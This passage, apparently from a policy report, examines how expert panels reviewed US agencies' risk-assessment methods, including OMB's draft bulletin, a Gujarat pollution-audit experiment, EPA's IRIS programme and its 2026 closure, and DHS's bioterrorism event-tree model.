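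OMB did not follow all the panel's advice. The panel wanted a description of agencies' current practice before OMB went any further, but Copeland noted that OMB had not produced one by March 2008. The panel had also objected to telling agencies always to give a range of plausible estimates, but Dudley and Hays wrote that expert panels agree agencies should give one whenever they quantify a risk, though the methods could vary with the context. A representative of OMB Watch, the group for which Kim wrote, suspected that OMB was trying to attach its newer policies to the old principles.

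### Why a draft is easier to change

The bulletin was much easier for OMB to drop because it was only a draft. No assessor had used it and no regulation depended on it. If OMB had been applying it for twenty years, withdrawing it would have raised doubts about every assessment made under it, and companies might have sued over rules based on those assessments. Staff would have had to learn a new method, and officials who had defended the bulletin in public would have had to admit a mistake.

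The National Research Council expected that adopting the bulletin would mean hiring specialists, retraining nearly all the existing staff and finishing fewer assessments. By withdrawing it, OMB let the agencies carry on as before, which most of them probably preferred. Because the panel was in effect defending established practice, it did not have to overcome the agencies' habits, as a panel that criticises an agency's existing method does.

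OMB's response to the separate recommendations fits this explanation. It withdrew the proposal as the panel recommended, which took a memorandum, but it had not done the recommended study of current practice, which would have taken months of work across the government. The withdrawal is therefore good evidence that a panel can stop a bad proposal, but much weaker evidence that a panel can get an agency to replace a method it already uses.

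### An experiment on who pays the auditor

OMB did not pick its reviewers. We can't tell from a single case whether that is why the panel was candid, because nobody knows what a panel chosen by OMB would have written. Researchers in India made this kind of comparison directly.

In Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential for pollution must submit a yearly environmental audit. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly assigned about half of all 473 plants subject to the audit in two industrial regions to the new system, and the rest kept the old one.

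The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was often less than it cost to take the required measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
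- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year the engineers also checked plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know these checks might happen. Those auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and other airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

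The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 per cent but did not end them. Auditors still reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the researchers' own network, gives the reduction as 28 per cent. Duflo and colleagues attribute it to fear of the regulator, which did punish serious violators. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at least once to roughly one plant in ten.

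The old system had rules against conflicts of interest. An auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team could audit at most fifteen plants a year, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. These rules didn't work while plants chose and paid the auditors and hardly anyone checked the readings. Before the study began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the audits were unreliable.

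The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. They have some evidence that pay for accuracy helped in the second year, but it doesn't come from random assignment. The regulator's leaders approved changes to the scheme in 2012, and the revised scheme of January 2015 cited the study. According to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the research, the regulator adopted random assignment and a predetermined fee. If it did not also keep the repeat measurements and the bonuses, the results might be worse than in the experiment.

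The regulator was also under legal pressure to act. Manufacturers had sued to abolish the audits, complaining that the regulator never used them. In 2010 the state's High Court kept the audits and ordered the regulator to act on their findings, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016). The ruling must have made the results harder to ignore, but it did not start the reform, because the regulator had already sought out the researchers in 2009.

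### From polluting plants to agencies

The figure of 80 per cent can't be applied to government agencies, because it comes from textile mills. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other sectors or countries. A plant that fails an audit may be shut down, whereas an agency that gets a bad review mostly suffers embarrassment. The auditors depended on repeat business from plants, but members of an Academies committee are unpaid and have scientific reputations to protect, which should make them less willing to slant a report.

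The experiment also relied on a second measurement of the same thing, which reviews of method usually lack. An engineer can return to a chimney and find out whether the auditor lied, but nobody can check a low-dose cancer estimate that way. A panel that is too lenient with an agency is therefore harder to catch and penalise.

The general mechanism probably carries over. The same people reported differently when the party they examined no longer chose and paid them, and when someone checked their work. When an agency hires a contractor to organise a review of its method, and may hire that contractor again, the arrangement is fairly close to the old system in Gujarat. Review by an Academies committee is further from it, because the sponsor pays for the committee but doesn't appoint it.

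### Balance and the EPA's Science Advisory Board

The Federal Advisory Committee Act is the main protection when an agency appoints its own advisory committee. It requires a committee to be "fairly balanced" in its members' points of view and in the functions it performs, and it calls for safeguards against improper influence by the appointing official or any special interest. The Act doesn't specify which points of view to balance, so a committee on pesticides could balance manufacturers against environmental groups, or toxicologists against epidemiologists, and the two committees might give different advice.

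Conflict-of-interest rules are more specific. Most outside experts on these committees count as temporary government employees, and a criminal statute bars them from taking part in matters that affect their own finances unless the agency grants a waiver. The act requires the Academies to try to avoid conflicts on their own committees and to disclose publicly any they can't avoid. It also bars agencies from using the advice of an Academies committee that an agency has managed or controlled.

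These rules leave agencies a lot of discretion. At the EPA, for example, the administrator appoints the members of the Science Advisory Board. In October 2017 the administrator, Scott Pruitt, barred scientists who held EPA grants from the agency's advisory committees. He argued that people who depend on the agency for money can't advise it independently, and the EPA said that members of three committees had received about $77 million in grants over three years. He also wanted more members from state, local and tribal governments. Critics replied that researchers win these grants in open competition and owe the agency no particular conclusion. They also objected that the ban excluded many leading academics but not scientists paid by regulated companies.

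In 2019 GAO reported that the share of academics on the board had dropped by 27 percentage points, and that the EPA had skipped the step in its own appointment process where staff document why they recommend each candidate. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA had not adequately explained why it barred grant holders from serving when government ethics rules allowed them to. The agency gave up the ban.

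Pruitt's argument resembles the case for reform in Gujarat, and it shouldn't be dismissed just because it suited him. But the Gujarat reform took the choice of auditor away from the party with an interest in the result, while Pruitt's grant ban narrowed the pool of candidates and left the choice with the administrator.

His successors used the same power to dismiss entire panels. In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed every member of the board and of the agency's clean air committee and invited them to reapply. He said he was restoring scientific integrity after the previous administration's appointments, while critics accused him of removing people who disagreed with him. In January 2025, days after President Trump returned to office, the EPA again dismissed the members of both panels, saying it wanted advice in line with its legal obligations and core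 mission.

New members do not always give the advice an administrator wants. At the end of 2019 the board, by then mostly Trump appointees, published draft reports that criticised the scientific basis of several of the administration's proposals, including its narrower definition of protected waters. But repeated dismissals can weaken a board whatever its members' views. Reviews take months or years, and an agency that expects a new board after the next election has less reason to follow the current board's advice.

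### Close panels and distant ones

Total independence would also have drawbacks. Random assignment works for pollution audits because any certified auditor can take the same readings. The National Research Council pointed out in 2007 that experts in risk assessment are not interchangeable in this way. A toxicologist picked at random might be no help in assessing the risk of a dam failure, and the people who know most about an agency's method have often worked for the agency, taken its money or argued with it for years.

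OMB's bulletin shows that outsiders can make mistakes because they don't know an agency's work well. OMB was outside the agencies' laboratories and assessment offices, and the Center for Progressive Reform, which opposed the bulletin, complained that OMB's staff were mostly economists and budget analysts. OMB wrote a definition that covered the testing of fireworks, apparently without realising it, and set standards without knowing how far agencies already met them. The panel corrected these errors largely by asking the agencies.

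Closeness also has drawbacks, as Katzen's role shows. The panel she sat on led OMB to drop the bulletin, and OMB went back to the principles she had issued twelve years earlier. She later told a reporter that the new memorandum responded to the panel's criticism. A supporter of the bulletin could reasonably have resented this. But there is no sign that she steered the result. All eighteen members, including Katzen, agreed, and the panel's strongest objections concerned statistics and toxicology rather than White House procedure.

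The 2007 review handled the conflict between independence and knowledge fairly well by hearing from the agencies without giving them control. Agency staff testified in public and answered written questions, and the panel printed their answers so that readers could check how it had interpreted them. Neither OMB nor the agencies chose the panel's members or edited its report. But the panel could not compel answers, and three of the fourteen bodies ignored its questions.

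## How the EPA adopted advice on chemical assessment and then closed the programme

The EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), unlike OMB's draft bulletin, was already in use when a National Academies panel criticised its methods in 2011. It had been assessing chemicals for about 25 years, so following the panel's advice meant changing how dozens of scientists worked. Over the next decade the EPA did much of what that panel and its successors asked, but in April 2026 it ended the programme. Another EPA office, which assesses chemicals under a different law, got a much worse review in 2021. Comparing the two helps to explain when an agency changes a method it already uses.

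### What IRIS produced

IRIS staff carried out the first two of the Red Book's four steps, identifying a chemical's harms and relating them to the dose, and derived toxicity values from the results. A reference value is roughly the highest exposure people can have over a lifetime without appreciable harm, and a unit risk is the extra chance of cancer for each unit of exposure. If a chemical has a unit risk of 1 in 10,000 per microgram in a cubic metre of air, people who breathe half a microgram per cubic metre all their lives have an estimated extra cancer risk of 1 in 20,000. Staff in other offices had to find out how much of a chemical people were breathing and decide what to do about it.

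Those offices relied heavily on IRIS. According to *EPA Moves to Dismantle the IRIS Centralized Chemical Risk Assessment* (Targ, Leopold and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's analysis for its industrial clients, IRIS values were the default basis for assessing risks at sites in Superfund, a federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste. They also supported air pollutant limits and drinking water goals, and state agencies routinely built them into their own standards.

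The EPA's regulatory offices wrote the first IRIS summaries themselves, according to the agency's deputy administrator, Fotouhi (2026), in *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*. In 1996 the EPA moved the work to its research office and added outside peer review of each assessment. From 2004 OMB coordinated comments from other agencies, and by 2009 the process had 13 steps. Assessments of single chemicals therefore went through extensive review before 2011, but the staff still had no single handbook for choosing and weighing studies.

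### How a systematic review works

Most of the panels' advice was about systematic review, which medical researchers developed to a high standard before toxicologists adopted it. The National Academies' *The Use of Systematic Review in EPA's Toxic Substances Control Act* (2021) defines it as an investigation of a specific question that uses methods fixed in advance to find, select, assess and summarise separate studies. In a traditional review, an experienced toxicologist reads the studies she considers relevant and explains what they show. Her conclusions may well be right, but a reader can't tell which studies she missed or why she trusted one more than another.

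A systematic review starts with a question that names a population, an exposure, a comparison and an outcome. For example, do rats that breathe chloroform get more liver disease than rats that breathe clean air? The reviewers then write a protocol, which lists the databases they will search, the search terms, and the rules for including or excluding a study. They should finish the protocol before they search, because a reviewer who has already seen the results can write a rule that seems reasonable but excludes the studies with unwelcome results.

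Two people then screen the studies independently, so that one person's mistake or preference doesn't decide which studies are included. Reviewers then rate each included study for risk of bias, meaning features of its design that could push the result in one direction. In animal studies, for example, pups from the same mother resemble each other, so a researcher who treats ten siblings as ten unrelated animals will overstate the evidence.

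Finally, the reviewers judge the strength of the human and animal evidence against written criteria, then combine them by a stated rule to reach an overall conclusion. Studies of how a chemical acts inside the body can strengthen or weaken either type of evidence.

These steps determine which studies count and how much weight each gets. Assessors must still choose which curve to draw through the results at low doses and how large a safety margin to leave for children. Those choices rest partly on policy, and they became the main issue in 2026.

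### From formaldehyde to a third review

In 2011 a panel reviewed the EPA's draft IRIS assessment of formaldehyde, a common industrial chemical. The panel also criticised the IRIS programme's general methods and recommended changes, including a standard approach to combining human, animal and mechanistic evidence. Congress then told the EPA to act on the advice.

A second panel checked progress in 2014. It found substantial improvements and made another 38 recommendations. The most basic was to finish the handbook for IRIS staff, which the panel had seen only as an incomplete draft.

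The third check, the National Academies' *Progress Toward Transforming the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) Program* (2018), concluded that the EPA had been responsive and had made "substantial progress". The EPA requested and paid for this review, according to the National Academies' news release *EPA's IRIS Program Has Made Substantial Progress, Says New Report* (2018). Six of the committee's nine members came from universities. The others were a retired fellow of a national laboratory, a research fellow at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble and the director of California's environmental health agency.

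The National Academies thought the reforms had sped up in the year before the 2018 review, after the programme got new leaders. The new IRIS director had long experience of developing systematic reviews and applying them to chemicals. By then the main recommendations were four to seven years old and money for contractors was shrinking, so the advice probably needed somebody inside the programme who knew how to carry it out.

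### Forty-three findings

Five of the 38 recommendations from 2014 had two parts, which the committee treated separately, making 43 items. The National Academies published a finding on each item but did not grade them. One can count an item as done if the finding describes the EPA doing roughly what the 2014 panel asked and mentions no gap, and as partly done if it mentions a gap or unfinished work. The findings then divide as follows.

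| Status in 2018 | Planning the review, finding and rating studies | Combining evidence and deriving toxicity values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| Partly done | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Not examined | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Outside the programme's scope | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All items | 33 | 10 | 43 |

The completed items include having two people screen studies, putting a trained information specialist on the assessment team, and taking public comment on the plan for each assessment. The EPA also told the committee that it now routinely gave both a central estimate and a more cautious bound for the dose on which it bases a toxicity value. OMB had demanded central estimates in its bulletin, and a scientific panel wanted them too, but alongside the cautious bound.

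One of the 13 partly completed items was the 2014 panel's request that assessors consider who had funded a study when judging its risk of bias. By 2018 EPA staff were recording the funder, but the committee couldn't tell how they used the information. The EPA had also left selective reporting of results, a standard type of bias, out of its ratings of human studies. It was still testing statistical methods for combining different kinds of evidence, and it had not written the guidelines on uncertainty that the panel had requested.

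The committee did not properly examine four items. For example, it never discussed with the EPA whether the agency gave technical help to groups too poor to comment on assessments, or when staff should stop adding new studies. It also checked the 2014 recommendations without separately reviewing those from 2011.

The three items outside the programme's scope were a possible register of toxicology studies, better reporting standards across the field, and more uniform guidelines for cancer and other diseases. All three depended on people the IRIS director did not manage. The Red Book's common guidelines had failed for much the same reason.

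The implementation rate here too depends on how the items are counted. The EPA had done 23 of 43 items, or 53 per cent. The rate is 64 per cent without the items that the committee didn't examine or thought were beyond the programme, and 84 per cent of all 43 if partly implemented items count as done. Another reader might also classify a few items differently. For example, the recommendation to have two people rate each study for bias included measuring how often they agreed, but the finding doesn't cover whether the EPA did this.

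The split between the two columns matters more than the total. The EPA had done most of what the panel asked for on finding and rating studies, but only two of the ten items on combining the evidence and turning it into numbers. The unfinished items were harder, and for some of them no scientific field had good tools yet. But they also bore most directly on the figures that regulators used, which were mostly what companies fought over.

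### Slides, posters and a missing handbook

The committee got much of its information from the people it was judging. EPA staff gave presentations, showed posters and demonstrated software over a day and a half, and many of the findings cite their slides as evidence. The committee also read recent IRIS documents. The one it cited most was a draft protocol for chloroform, a plan for an assessment that staff had not yet carried out. Many items in the "done" row may therefore have existed only in written plans.

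The committee saw some evidence of EPA staff applying written criteria in a real dispute. In January 2018 the EPA had responded to a request from Denka Performance Elastomer to correct the agency's 2010 assessment of chloroprene, a chemical used to make synthetic rubber. Staff systematically reviewed the studies published since 2010, published their ratings of the studies' risk of bias, and gave their reasons for concluding that none justified reopening the assessment. The committee did not judge whether that conclusion was right.

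The committee never saw the revised handbook, which the EPA said was still under internal review and would probably come out in 2018. The committee accepted the protocols as a temporary substitute, although it couldn't judge how they would fit with the handbook, and urged the EPA to give the handbook high priority. It also noticed that staff were searching the literature while still writing the protocol. Working in that order lets results influence the rules, and the committee told staff to finish the protocol first.

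The EPA released a draft handbook in November 2020 and asked the National Academies to review it. A fourth panel's report came out on 30 November 2021 (Bergeson and Hutton, *EPA Announces Release of NASEM Peer Review of IRIS Handbook*, 2021). In the bound version, *Review of U.S. EPA's ORD Staff Handbook for Developing IRIS Assessments* (National Academies, 2022), the panel praised the methods as a possible model for other EPA programmes but found the handbook confusing. The word "protocol", for example, seemed to refer to as many as three kinds of document. The panel told the EPA to hire a professional editor and add a glossary.

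The panel's more serious criticisms were that the questions defining each review were too broad and that staff could drop evidence at later stages without sufficient explanation, which could allow selective use of studies. The panel wanted a final, dated version of each plan before an assessment began. It also asked the EPA to explain how staff should detect the influence of funding on results. Earlier panels had raised both points, the one about funding at least seven years before.

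The EPA published the final 243-page version, *ORD Staff Handbook for Developing IRIS Assessments* (2022), that December. The EPA says the handbook implements the National Academies' recommendations, though this is the agency's assessment of its own work. The National Law Review traces the handbook's approaches to the 2011 report. By that account, the advice took eleven years to become finished guidance, although staff had been using parts of it for much of that time.

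### A second office and a worse verdict

The EPA also assesses chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). Congress rewrote that law in 2016 and set strict deadlines for the agency to evaluate the risks of chemicals already in commerce. The Office of Pollution Prevention and Toxics carries out all four steps of these risk assessments, and its conclusions can lead directly to restrictions on a product. In 2018, the year of the favourable IRIS review, the office issued its own guidance on systematic review.

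The EPA asked the National Academies whether the office's process was comprehensive, workable, objective and transparent. In February 2021 the National Academies panel reported that it was "in strong consensus" that the process did not meet those criteria, as quoted in the National Law Review. The panel urged the office to adopt standard terms for the strength of evidence. It also wanted the office's staff to join wider efforts to develop and test review methods, according to Safety+Health's *EPA should ‘reconsider’ strategy for chemical risk evaluations*. IRIS staff had already been doing such work for years with the World Health Organization, European food regulators and others.

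*Charting a Path Forward*, a 2022 paper by McPartland, Shaffer and colleagues in *Environmental Health Perspectives*, compared the office's first ten evaluations with the National Academies' recommendations. They concluded that the office had departed from the recommendations in ways that made it underestimate people's exposures and the risks to their health. *Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) Implementation*, another analysis of the same ten evaluations, reached a similar conclusion. It criticised the systematic reviews, and also faulted the office for leaving out some uses of the chemicals and some routes of exposure, and for not adding up exposures from several sources.

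McPartland worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, an environmental group with a strong interest in stricter regulation. Neither analysis could compare the evaluations with the true risks, because nobody knows them. The inference is fairly safe where the office left out a route of exposure, since that can only lower an estimate of total exposure. It is weaker where the search for studies was faulty, because the search could have missed evidence of safety as well as evidence of harm. Some of the omissions also reflected the office's view of what the law required, so a better systematic review would not have fixed them.

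On the day the National Academies published their report, the office announced that it was updating its approach, according to *EPA to Update "Systematic Review" Approach for Chemical Risk Evaluations* (2021), a notice from AIHA, an association of occupational hygienists. The office dropped the 2018 method and drafted another. But a critic at the University of California, San Francisco, quoted in Inside EPA's *Academics Renew Calls For Bolstered TSCA Systematic Review Model*, said the new draft repeated flaws that advisers had already warned about.

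In 2024 the EPA also amended its rule for carrying out these evaluations, and in September 2025 it proposed amending it again. UCSF PRHE (2025), the same university group that had criticised the draft method, objected that the proposal would revise or rescind many of the 2024 improvements. By June 2026 the office had a new approach to finishing overdue evaluations faster. Borst (2026), in *Watchdog warns of safety shortcut in EPA chemical reviews*, reported that a watchdog had warned that this approach endangered safety.

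### Why the two offices differed

The politics of the time don't explain much of the difference. The IRIS reforms sped up in 2017 and 2018, under the same administration whose chemicals office produced the method that the National Academies rejected. Both offices belonged to the EPA, and National Academies panels reviewed both.

Deadlines are a better explanation. The 2021 panel acknowledged that the TSCA office had faced substantial challenges in adopting review methods on the schedule Congress had set. The office had to invent a procedure and apply it to ten chemicals at once. IRIS had no statutory deadlines, so its staff could delay assessments while they worked out how to do them, though people complained about how long IRIS took.

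Expertise probably mattered as well. IRIS hired a specialist to run the programme, trained its staff and set up a working group on systematic review. It could have shared this expertise with the other office, but nothing required that office to accept it. According to Bergeson and Hutton, the EPA noted in the 2020 draft of the handbook that the handbook was not guidance for other EPA programmes.

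The TSCA office also had more at stake, because a change in how its staff weighed a study could affect whether a company could go on selling a chemical. IRIS staff were one step removed from such decisions, which perhaps made it easier to argue about method on its merits. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with only two offices to compare.

The timing of the reviews explains part of the difference. The National Academies judged the TSCA method three years after the office issued it. IRIS had been running for 26 years when it got its first bad review, and three years later it still had only an incomplete handbook. A panel that returned to the TSCA office in 2024 or 2028 might have found similar progress. The 2025 proposal makes that less likely, but it also means the TSCA office never had a decade of steady pressure in one direction.

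### The memorandum of April 2026

On 27 April 2026 Fotouhi sent the EPA's senior officials a six-page memorandum in which he assigned the work of IRIS to the regulatory offices and told them to review their past uses of IRIS values. He did not explicitly say that he was closing the programme. ProPublica, the newsroom that obtained the memorandum, reported in an article republished by Salon that the EPA had already reassigned most of the programme's scientists over the previous year. The research office that housed IRIS had also closed by then. *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that a unit inside the administrator's own office replaced it.

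Fotouhi mainly argued that a single office shouldn't make policy judgements for the whole agency, because the right answers depend on the law in question. Assessors make such judgements when they decide how large a safety factor to apply, which group of people to protect and which dose-response curve to use at low doses. He added that the regulatory offices had had little say in IRIS assessments and lost time reconciling IRIS values with their own legal duties. He also pointed out that Congress had never authorised the programme in statute.

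He also complained that IRIS staff made a cautious assumption at every step, which could make the final value absurdly low. His example was ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals and their suppliers use to sterilise equipment. Critics said the IRIS value was at least 10,000 times below the levels that occur naturally in the human body.

Fotouhi's figures leave most of that gap unexplained. He says the choice of dose-response model and the use of a cautious statistical limit made the value up to five times too low, but correcting for both would still leave it at least 2,000 times below natural levels. A very low value isn't necessarily wrong, because the body's own ethylene oxide might cause some cancers, but it is awkward for a regulator who has to set a limit.

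Fotouhi's argument about policy is stronger, and the Red Book committee had also advised against putting assessment and regulation in separate organisations. But the National Academies noted in 2018 that good practice in medicine keeps the people who review the evidence independent of those who regulate, and they counted IRIS's place in the research office as a strength. Fotouhi did not discuss this advice or any of the National Academies' reviews of IRIS, and wrote only that changes to the programme had "not fully addressed" many people's concerns.

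He also cited the TSCA office as one that already did its own hazard assessments, in line with what he called rigorous requirements. The National Academies had rejected that office's review method five years earlier. He moved the work from a programme whose methods the panels had praised to a group of offices including the one they had criticised most.

### Support and objections

Industry had wanted this for some time. More than 80 trade groups signed a letter against IRIS in January 2025, according to *Catfish Farmers, Undertakers, Miners Celebrate Major Trump Admin EPA Deregulation*, an approving report in the conservative Western Journal. The signatories included funeral directors, who use formaldehyde and feared rules based on its IRIS value. Republicans in Congress introduced bills that year to stop the EPA from using IRIS assessments in regulation, but the bills never came to a vote.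 In February 2026 the head of the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, said it was "time to eliminate IRIS once and for all", as Bloomberg Government's *Industry Group Seeks to End Use of Certain EPA Toxicity Values* (2026) reports.

Critics expect companies to use the memorandum against existing rules and permits. Robert Sussman, a lawyer who has worked for chemical companies, environmental groups and the EPA, told ProPublica that anyone who wanted to ignore a permit could now call the IRIS number behind it invalid. The EPA replied that nobody could ignore a regulation because of the memorandum, and that any revision would require public participation. ProPublica also reported that Fotouhi, as a lawyer in private practice, had represented a company that uses ethylene oxide. The EPA said he had met all his ethical obligations.

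Former EPA officials objected too, in the Environmental Protection Network's *Former EPA Officials Warn EPA Directive Will Leave Communities Less Protected*. One of them, Jennifer Orme-Zavaleta, had signed the EPA's reply on chloroprene in 2018, so she was defending work she had helped lead.

Some of the doubts came from people who were not seeking stricter rules. In *Adios, IRIS*, Goldhaber thought that the regulatory offices might gain flexibility and more current science, but might also recreate the inconsistency that IRIS was set up to prevent. Targ and colleagues warned their clients about the same inconsistency. If the air office and the waste office choose different values for one chemical, a factory could face two official estimates of the same danger.

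### What became of the reformed methods

The EPA's written methods were still available in late August 2026. Its *Integrated Risk Information System* website offered the assessments and a page of guidelines and tools, under a notice that IRIS values are "not necessarily intended for use as regulatory levels". Fotouhi promised that finished assessments and the information gathered for unfinished ones would stay public. But ProPublica reported that IRIS staff had completed an assessment of PFNA, one of the long-lasting "forever chemicals", in April 2025 and that the EPA had refused to publish it.

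Targ and colleagues noted that Fotouhi gave the regulatory offices no replacement method. He also did not tell them to use the IRIS handbook. Each office can decide how to assess hazards and publish the results. The scientists who moved to other parts of the agency may keep their working habits, and an office that wants a tested procedure can still use the handbook. Either could happen without an order, and outsiders would find it hard to detect.

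The advice on systematic review completed three of the four stages of adoption. The EPA accepted it, wrote it into guidance and used it in at least some assessments, but the reforms did not survive a change of leaders. The panels had improved how IRIS staff found and judged studies. Better searches and bias ratings could not satisfy the programme's opponents, who cared more about the cautious toxicity values and the regulations based on them.

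Formaldehyde, the chemical that started the reforms, shows how quickly an agency with several sets of reviewers can turn away from the results and still say that it is following expert advice. IRIS eventually finished its assessment, and the TSCA office used the IRIS values in a risk evaluation that the EPA issued in January 2025. *EPA Seeks Public Comment On Updated Formaldehyde Risk Assessment Under TSCA* (Zaleski, 2026) reports that the EPA proposed to drop those values that December. The agency still considered formaldehyde an unreasonable risk, but wanted to base its calculations on irritation of the eyes and airways. In support, it cited concerns about the IRIS values from two other groups of outside advisers, the Human Studies Review Board and the Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals.

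## How Homeland Security disputed the review of its bioterrorism risk assessment

The EPA asked for the reviews of IRIS and mostly accepted them for about a decade. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also requested a review of its bioterrorism risk assessment, but it rejected the review's main conclusion and published a long rebuttal. The assessment, first completed in 2006, ranks biological agents by the danger they would pose in terrorists' hands. A 2004 presidential directive required DHS to assess biological threats every two years, to help the government decide where to spend money on biodefence.

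### A tree of probabilities

DHS borrowed its method from nuclear engineering. Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident by drawing an event tree, in which each fork is an uncertain event and each branch has a probability. They multiply the probabilities along a path to get the path's probability, then multiply that by the harm at the end. A path that has two steps with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 and ends in 1,000 deaths has a probability of 0.1 and adds 100 expected deaths to the total.

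*Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter in the panel's National Academies Press report, describes the method. The 2006 tree had 17 steps, and DHS worked through it separately for each of 28 agents. Some steps were choices by terrorists and others were attempts to stop them, but DHS treated them all as chance events. Experts gave a range for each probability because they were unsure. A computer drew values from these ranges 500 times, producing 500 versions of the tree for each agent. DHS then ranked the agents by their average expected deaths and showed how far the estimates varied.

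### Two verdicts from one panel

The National Research Council panel first met in August 2006 and published an interim report, based on briefings, early in 2007. DHS later quoted that report's judgement that the method was "adequate but incomplete". The final report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), was far harsher. The panel found mathematical mistakes that had "corrupted results", models much more detailed than the data could support, and basic problems in how DHS represented terrorists. The last of its 13 recommendations was that DHS not base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults.

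The panel said it had received the assessment itself only after issuing its interim report. DHS (2008) disputed this in a technical review of the panel's draft, citing security records showing that it had sent copies in October 2006 to the National Academies and to two panel members, Gerald Brown and the chair, Gregory Parnell. Both accounts could be true if the other members had not yet seen the assessment. But the panel had already criticised how the assessment treated terrorists' choices when it issued the interim report, so late access doesn't fully explain why it later rejected the assessment partly for the same fault.

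DHS also complained that the panel had gone beyond its charge. The charge had six points, all about method, but by DHS's count more than a third of the recommendations concerned the scope of the assessment, which the White House had set. The panel members disagreed. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), published in *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*, says the panel considered the assessment's usefulness to policymakers because the presidential directive had made that the assessment's purpose. The panel would have struggled to judge the method without asking what it was for, but the narrow charge gave DHS a reason to dismiss some of the advice.

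Parnell also had a stake in one of the alternatives. DHS pointed out that he had been presenting a model from the report's appendix at national conferences as the best solution for bioterrorism risk. That doesn't make the model wrong, and few people qualified to chair the panel would have had no views of their own on the subject.

### An attacker who adapts

The panel's most important objection was that DHS had assigned fixed probabilities to terrorists' choices, as if they were natural hazards like earthquakes, even though terrorists can switch targets when the first one is better defended.

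Suppose terrorists will attempt one attack, on either target A or target B, and a successful attack on either would kill 100 people. Experts think there is a 70 per cent chance the terrorists will choose A and a 30 per cent chance they will choose B. Without defence, the expected number of deaths is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 = 100.

The government then builds a defence that stops every attack on A. If the probabilities stay fixed, expected deaths fall to 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the defence seems to save 70 lives. But terrorists who can see the defence will attack B instead and kill 100 people, so the defence saves nobody.

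Real terrorists may notice some defences and miss others. If terrorists who would have chosen A notice the defence and switch to B with probability *s*, expected deaths are 30 + 70*s*. Keeping the attack probabilities fixed is equivalent to assuming that *s* is zero.

| Expected deaths | Never switch (*s* = 0) | Switch half the time (*s* = 0.5) | Always switch (*s* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 100 | 100 |
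| A protected | 30 | 65 | 100 |
| A and B protected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assumption also affects what the government should do next. With fixed probabilities, protecting B as well as A saves only 30 more lives, so a government short of money might reasonably stop at A. If the terrorists always switch, protecting A alone saves no one, but protecting both saves all 100 people.

DHS replied that its experts had already taken into account that terrorists are intelligent. Intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities. According to DHS, a panel member, Stephen Pollock, agreed at a meeting in February 2007 that the analysts could have done this. The panel found no evidence that they had analysed the decisions in enough depth. Even if they had, their probabilities would apply only to the defences that existed at the time. In the example, 70 and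 30 per cent might be excellent estimates, but they would no longer hold once the government protected A.

The experts DHS consulted conceded the panel's point that the old probabilities can't be used to judge a new defence. DHS (2008) attached to its technical review a note by Detlof von Winterfeldt, a professor at the University of Southern California, and Barry Ezell, an army analyst. They defended event trees as a useful way to break a huge range of possible attacks into manageable parts. They also thought experts could judge relative probabilities, such as which of two kinds of attack is more likely, more easily than absolute ones. But they wrote that analysts must reassess the probabilities whenever the government introduces new defences. They disagreed with the panel mainly about whether experts or a model should supply the new probabilities.

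DHS also polled seven specialists in risk and decision analysis. Five agreed with von Winterfeldt and Ezell that event trees are useful for assessing terrorism risk. The other two had reservations about relying on event trees alone, but wanted to add other methods rather than abandon them.

This is weaker support than it sounds. The specialists may not have known the 2006 assessment, so they answered a general question about event trees, while the panel had judged one particular use of them. The note cited work by three of the five supporters as examples of the approach, and DHS planned to use economic models from von Winterfeldt's research centre in its next assessment. The poll is decent evidence that specialists would not have agreed to reject event trees altogether, but weak evidence about whether DHS had used them well.

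### The panel's alternatives

DHS had a better argument against the panel's alternatives. The panel suggested three kinds of model, all of which calculate what terrorists would do rather than relying on experts' predictions. The first represents terrorists' actions as decisions and leaves only matters such as an attack's success to chance. In the second, the government chooses its defences, the terrorists see them and pick the attack that suits them best, and the government then responds with whatever it has prepared. The third uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does, and lets the outcomes vary at random.

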